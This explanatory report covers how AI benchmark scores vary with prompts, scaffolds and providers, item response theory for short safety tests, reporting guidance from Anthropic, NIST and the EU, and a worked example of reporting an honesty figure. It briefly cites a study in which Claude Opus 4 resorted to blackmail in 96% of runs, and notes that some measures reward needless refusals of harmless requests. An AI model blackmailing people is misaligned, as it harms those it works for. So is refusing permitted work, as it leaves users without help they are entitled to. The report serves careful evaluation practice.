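It is hard to rerun a test exactly. The research group Epoch AI regularly runs other people's benchmarks, and its *Why benchmarking is hard* gives figures for how much a single model's score can change when the test questions stay the same.

| What changed | Model and test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Between 74% and 80% |
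| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond | From about 80% to below 40% |
| Programming interface | A MiniMax model on tau-bench (customer service tasks) | 23 points, as reported by MiniMax |

The first row is the weakest evidence. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a 6-point difference between two settings has a margin of error of about ±8 points if the two sets of answers are independent. Epoch AI reports that the differences were not statistically significant and that scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributes the spread to the configuration and does not mention either finding.

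The scaffold is the software that operates an agent, including its prompts and tools. Its effect is larger, and it can change unnoticed between a developer's reports. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified results over several releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 489 of the 500 tasks with three tools, including a planning tool. Claude 4 attempted all 500 tasks without the planning tool. Later scores were averages over 5 trials, then 25, then 5 again.

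Epoch AI found that the choice of hosting company caused the most variation. The GLM-4.6 figures in the table come from The Decoder's description of Epoch AI's chart, which covers 15 providers. Much of the spread had little to do with the quality of the model's answers. Some providers returned error messages, empty replies or replies that broke off early, and Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers if they persisted after three retries. One provider did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort performed the same.

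These are capability tests, where a missing answer lowers the score, but in a test of values a missing answer could raise it. If a grader passes every reply without harmful content, it will pass an empty reply to a harmful request, and an unreliable provider will make the model look safer.

Using the developer's own service avoids some of these faults, but Epoch AI notes that it often has weaker data security guarantees than other providers. An evaluator with a secret test set may therefore have to choose between protecting the scenarios and testing the most faithful version of the model.

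Using the same provider and model name may not be enough to replicate a result. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to one service two months apart and found that 33.6% of the graded answers had changed, when ordinary variation for that service would have changed about 2%. The baseline for ordinary variation has to come from repeated runs with the same grader. Across services, a median of 2.8% of results changed between repeats on one benchmark and 25% on another, whose grader was sensitive to small differences in wording.

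A replication therefore needs the following from the original study:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates
- the full prompts, temperature, length limit and reasoning setting
- the scaffold and its tools
- the rule for errors, retries and empty replies
- the grader's version and instructions

### When ten items are enough

The sample sizes at the start assume that every scenario is equally informative. *Item response theory* (IRT), a method from educational testing, estimates how informative each item is and can sometimes work with far fewer scenarios. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models in August 2026.

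Their model gives the probability that a language model answers an item safely as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's position on the scale that the benchmark measures, which the method calls its ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises around b. The information an item provides about θ is

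a² × P(1 − P)

Suppose a model has an ability of 1. It has a 98% chance of passing an easy item with a difficulty of −3 and a discrimination of 1, and that item provides 0.018 units of information. It has a 50% chance of passing an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, which provides 1 unit. The second item provides about as much information as 57 items like the first, because nearly every model passes the easy one.

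An adaptive test uses this. It starts with an estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the item that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a and b from three-quarters of the models, then tested the procedure on the rest. On three benchmarks (two of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that look harmful), about ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The adaptive items replaced between 296 and 1,318 items per benchmark.

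The advantage shrank as the tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection predicted the full score at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that tests could be much shorter on other benchmarks too, but they judged a short test by whether it ranked models in the same order as the full one.

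A larger test can also be a worse one if it mixes behaviours that conflict. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the scores partly cancelled out when averaged over all eight benchmarks. With the scores on harmless requests reversed, 25 random items reproduced the overall ranking much better, and the correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The reversed average is a more coherent measure of strictness, but it would be a poor measure of good behaviour because it rewards needless refusals.

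The short tests work because they draw on thousands of earlier answers, so they don't justify a claim based on ten scenarios that an author has just written. For HarmBench, one of the two benchmarks of harmful requests, the full data comprise 296 items and up to 192 models, or nearly 57,000 answers. Even that was barely enough. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted each separately without extra statistical constraints, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other, compared with 76% when the constraints were used. An author with ten new scenarios and one assistant cannot estimate a or b.

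The raw score on ten adaptive items also can't be read as a consistency rate. The procedure selects items that the model has about an even chance of passing, so a very safe model and a fairly unsafe one might each pass five of their ten. The two models would differ in which items they passed, and interpreting that difference requires the calibration.

Adaptive tests are also poor at finding rare failures because they skip items that almost every model passes. If an assistant has a dangerous weakness on one of those items, the test could miss it. A claim that the failure rate is below 1% still requires the 299 scenarios, drawn from the population the claim covers.

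Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a short test can reproduce a benchmark's score without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in real use, or that the same items will stay informative for future models. The invented author could use ten calibrated items to get a fair estimate of the assistant's HarmBench score, but those items were not calibrated to measure whether the assistant keeps its values when an honest answer would disappoint the user.

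## Reporting standards and how far they are followed

Readers cannot check the result of even a careful test if the report describes the test too briefly. In 2025 and 2026, several organisations published guidance on reporting. Most of it covers tests of what models can do rather than how they tend to behave, and almost none of it is binding.

### What the guidance asks for

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, is the guidance closest to the invented author's problem. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. According to Ryan, the guidance advises developers to define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the test's configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

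Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds that Anthropic distinguishes observational tests from causal ones. "The assistant was honest in 78% of scenarios" is an observation, while "This system prompt makes the assistant honest" is a causal claim that needs a comparison with the same scenarios without the prompt. Anthropic also counts a whole simulated conversation as a failure if the model responds inappropriately at any point. This rule is sensible for safety, but longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, so reports have to give the number of turns beside the percentage.

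Anthropic suggests, as a rough guide, that researchers seeking wellbeing grants use at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. Running 20 scenarios fifty times each would not count as 1,000 distinct items. At an observed rate of 95%, the Wilson interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8% with 100 independent items and from 93.5% to 96.2% with 1,000. Anthropic also wants researchers to publish how often their graders agree with human experts, and to release enough code or data for a third party to reproduce the results.

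Bean and colleagues focus on whether a test measures what it is meant to. They recommend that designers define the phenomenon, measure only that, build a representative set of items, use statistical methods to compare models, analyse the errors and justify the test's construct validity. The invented author would have to define "keeping its values", explain why the chosen scenarios represent it, and read the failures to see what they have in common.

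NIST, the US standards agency, issued two relevant documents in early 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft that covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft on 30 January and took comments until 31 March. In July, an international group of government bodies was still citing that first draft.

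The other document, NIST AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (on similar questions in general). NIST's summary of the document, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Readers therefore can't interpret an interval unless the author states which accuracy was measured.

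Keller and colleagues tested their methods on results from 22 models. A set of these models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, results on the table questions were more consistent within each question but varied more from one question to another. Repeated runs would therefore add less information about table questions in general. A report that gives only the average omits this difference. NIST asks evaluators to disclose the statistical model they used and its assumptions.

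The government bodies that cited NIST's draft belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers, mostly on capability tests. It explicitly leaves out propensity tests, writing one's own tests and interpreting the results, which are the three things the invented author did.

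Some of the network's advice is still useful for a consistency figure. The network advises evaluators to record each change they make to a prompt or grading rule between runs, why they made it and how it affected the results. If the invented author had kept such a log, readers could have seen how many versions of the system prompt came before the one that scored 95%. The network also recommends checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

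NIST has started to address tests that organisations write for themselves. In August 2026, the American National Standards Institute announced that NIST was seeking comments on a draft framework for building customised evaluations (ANSI, 2026). STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, covers only what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. An author could borrow its approach for a consistency claim but could not claim to comply with it.

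### Who has to follow it

| Guidance | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Safety tests, including propensity | Advice |
| Anthropic, wellbeing guidance | Tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing | Advice to grant applicants |
| Bean and colleagues | Language model benchmarks | Academic recommendations |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Voluntary; first public draft |
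| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmarks | Published; not a regulation |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological capability tests | Voluntary |
| International Network | Automated tests, mainly of capability | Voluntary |

None of these is legally binding. The wellbeing guidance may influence practice more than most, because Anthropic is offering $5 million in grants and has told applicants what it looks for.

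European rules come closer to a binding standard. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not a product of flaws in the test), external validity (the result holds in real conditions) and reproducibility. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and following the Code is one way to show compliance. Signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, so the public may not see an interval beside a percentage. These rules don't cover someone who writes a forum post about a chatbot's identity.

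### What published figures leave out

Few benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models before this guidance appeared. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for this purpose. The figure covers benchmark papers, not company reports, and a paper that omits a confidence interval may still give the counts needed to calculate one.

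Anthropic's own figures have not always met the standard it sets for others. Its announcement on election safeguards gave no confidence interval and did not identify the grader. In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic lists a model that "grades itself or its relatives" as a common fault, yet it used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade Claude Opus 4.8, though it disclosed this and checked for favouritism. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up to Lynch and colleagues' blackmail study, is better reported, with run counts, Wilson intervals and a warning against ranking the models.

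Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued more broadly in 2025 that the companies' reports on dangerous capabilities mostly do not support their conclusions, because they rarely explain why a given result means a model is safe. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported, but the company didn't explain how it had concluded that the model was still below its threshold. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores with human performance.

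Stein-Perlman also pointed out that Anthropic did not repeat an earlier warning about one biology benchmark when it reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on it. When it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had described the benchmark as too saturated to rule out danger.

Another of his examples shows how much the scoring method can change a result. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, counting one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Either figure can be right, but a low score is reassuring in a test of dangerous capabilities, so a company has a reason to prefer the single attempt. In a test of good behaviour, where a high score is reassuring, it might prefer to count a scenario as passed if any attempt succeeded.

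The companies have answered parts of this criticism. Stein-Perlman observed that METR had scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on a set of research tasks, while Anthropic scored the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on the same set. Anthropic had fairly cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but this does not explain the gap. Stein-Perlman's main request was a modest one, that companies explain how they interpret their results and what results would change their minds. The same request makes sense for consistency figures. A developer that reports 92% consistency, for example, could state whether 85% would have delayed the release.

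### A missing answer counted as "no"

METR, an outside reviewer with more access than most readers, examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how Claude Opus 4.6 was being used, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model, or a less capable one, automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the survey results provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the survey framed them poorly for this purpose. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

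METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. This can matter in a small survey, though it would hardly matter in a large one. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and 19 answer "no" while one leaves the question blank. If the company reports 0 of 20, the exact 95% interval for the share who would say "yes" has an upper limit of 16.8%. Leaving the blank out gives 0 of 19 and an upper limit of 17.6%. If the blank stood for a "yes", the count would be 1 of 20 and the upper limit 24.9%. The same choice arises in a behavioural test when a model returns an empty reply or a run ends early.

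METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own later tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report. The updated review covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make in the public version. An appendix to each review describes how the two differ. METR recommends reading the original because it assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Publishing only the updated review would have made it harder for readers to see what the outside check had changed.

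### A minimum report

The guidance and the cases above suggest ten items that would let a reader judge a consistency figure. The table shows example entries for the invented author, who has now tested the assistant on 40 held-out scenarios. In this example, a second person has also graded the 40 answers without seeing the author's verdicts.

| Item | What to state | The invented test |
|---|---|---|
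| Claim | The behaviour and the conditions | The assistant answers honestly when honesty would disappoint an adult user |
| Scenarios: population and authorship | What they represent and who wrote them | Requests that fit this description, written by someone who had not seen the development scenarios |
| Scenarios and runs | Both counts, and the number of turns | 40 scenarios, one run each, one turn |
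| Exclusions | What the author dropped, when and why | None of the 40; no record of ideas discarded during development |
| Model version and settings | Exact version, dates, prompts and temperature | One dated version, tested on one day at temperature 1; system prompt published in full |
| Grader and its error | Who graded, and agreement with another grader | The author; both readers passed 29 answers and failed 8, and they disagreed on 3 |
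| Interval and clustering | Method, and the unit it treats as independent | Wilson, by scenario: 62.5% to 87.7% |
| Controls | Matched cases that could expose a misleading pass | None |
| Held-out result | Beside the development result | 31 of 40 (78%), compared with 19 of 20 (95%) in development |
| Released materials | Scenarios, answers, verdicts and plan | All of them; the author will write new scenarios for the next test |

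Several of these entries admit weaknesses in the test, and they are among the most useful. The controls row is empty, so an assistant that criticised everything might also have passed. The author could check for this by adding matched requests where the honest answer is good news. The grading row shows how easily the count could change with a different grader. If the second reader failed two of the author's passes and passed one of the author's failures, the second reader's verdicts would give a score of 30 of 40, or 75%.

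The original headline was "the assistant is 95% consistent". The data support this one instead:

"In 40 new scenarios where honesty would disappoint the user, the assistant answered honestly in 31 (78%; 95% interval 62% to 88%)."

The word "consistent" is gone because each scenario ran only once, so the test did not measure whether the assistant would answer the same way again. "Honestly" replaces "values" because the scenarios tested only honesty. Batalis recalls a similar dispute in graduate school over whether she could write that protein transport was "inhibited" or only "decreased". Her adviser insisted on precision, and she now thinks he was right. If the full sentence doesn't fit, the author could write that the assistant "usually" answered honestly in such scenarios, since even the lower limit is above half.

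The same table works for claims of bad behaviour. For Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate, the scenario row would read "one scenario, 100 runs", and the exclusions row would record the hundreds of prompts the researchers worked through to find it.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library, released in July, that calculates the interval from a table with one row per result. It offers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters for repeated runs, but the user has to choose between them. Chandrahas warns that the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent scores, so repeated runs call for the cluster bootstrap, which fails on a perfect score. For the 40 held-out scenarios with one run each, the Wilson interval is the better choice.

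Chandrahas used the library to re-examine a published ranking of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. The answers to individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas had to construct artificial data from the overall percentages. The real answers would have allowed a question-by-question comparison, which is usually more sensitive. This is a good reason to release the verdict on every scenario, even when an author cannot release the scenarios.

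### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Most of the minimum report takes very little effort, because the author already knows the model version, the number of runs and who wrote the scenarios. The held-out test, the second grader and the controls take more work. At the prices given earlier, $20 to write a scenario and $1 to run and grade it, 40 held-out scenarios cost $840 and a thousand would cost $21,000. A strict minimum of 1,000 would therefore keep many independent researchers from publishing, including some who have found a real problem, whereas a rule that authors must disclose the number would not.

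The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost, and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are acceptable. An author who cannot afford a control can write "none", as the invented author did. The claim must then be narrower, but the result is still worth publishing.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Published test items can also end up in training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks, giving this reason for withholding test data. Scale's new test has 600 questions about chemistry that could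 be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and publishing all of them would make the test less useful.

But keeping test items secret does not justify withholding other details of the test. A developer can publish the number of scenarios, who wrote them, the grading rule, the uncertainty interval and a few retired examples without revealing any live item. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later confirm that the developer had not swapped the scenarios after seeing the results.

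Someone outside the company has to check the hidden test items, because a secret test can have a flaw as basic as using 500 prime numbers and no composites. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. This arrangement is better than an unchecked figure, but the company still decides who gets access, and the public has to trust the reviewer's account.

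NIST is taking some of that control away from developers by testing models on hidden data. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, researchers who contribute a dataset learn how leading models perform on it. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that process images as well as text. A similar service for behavioural tests would let the invented author have the 40 scenarios run without publishing them.

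Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a company could truthfully fill in all ten rows for a test with easy scenarios and a lenient grader. Standard forms may also steer authors towards whatever is easy to count. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can favour qualities a machine can score over the quality the test is meant to measure. A form that rewards large samples would strengthen that bias.

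The prime-number test would have done well on most rows of the form, with 500 different numbers, named model versions, an objective grading rule and materials that others could rerun. Only two rows would have pointed to the flaw, with the population given as "prime numbers" and the controls as "none". An editor who only checked that every row had an entry would have approved the test, but asking what a model would score by always answering "prime" would have quickly revealed the problem.
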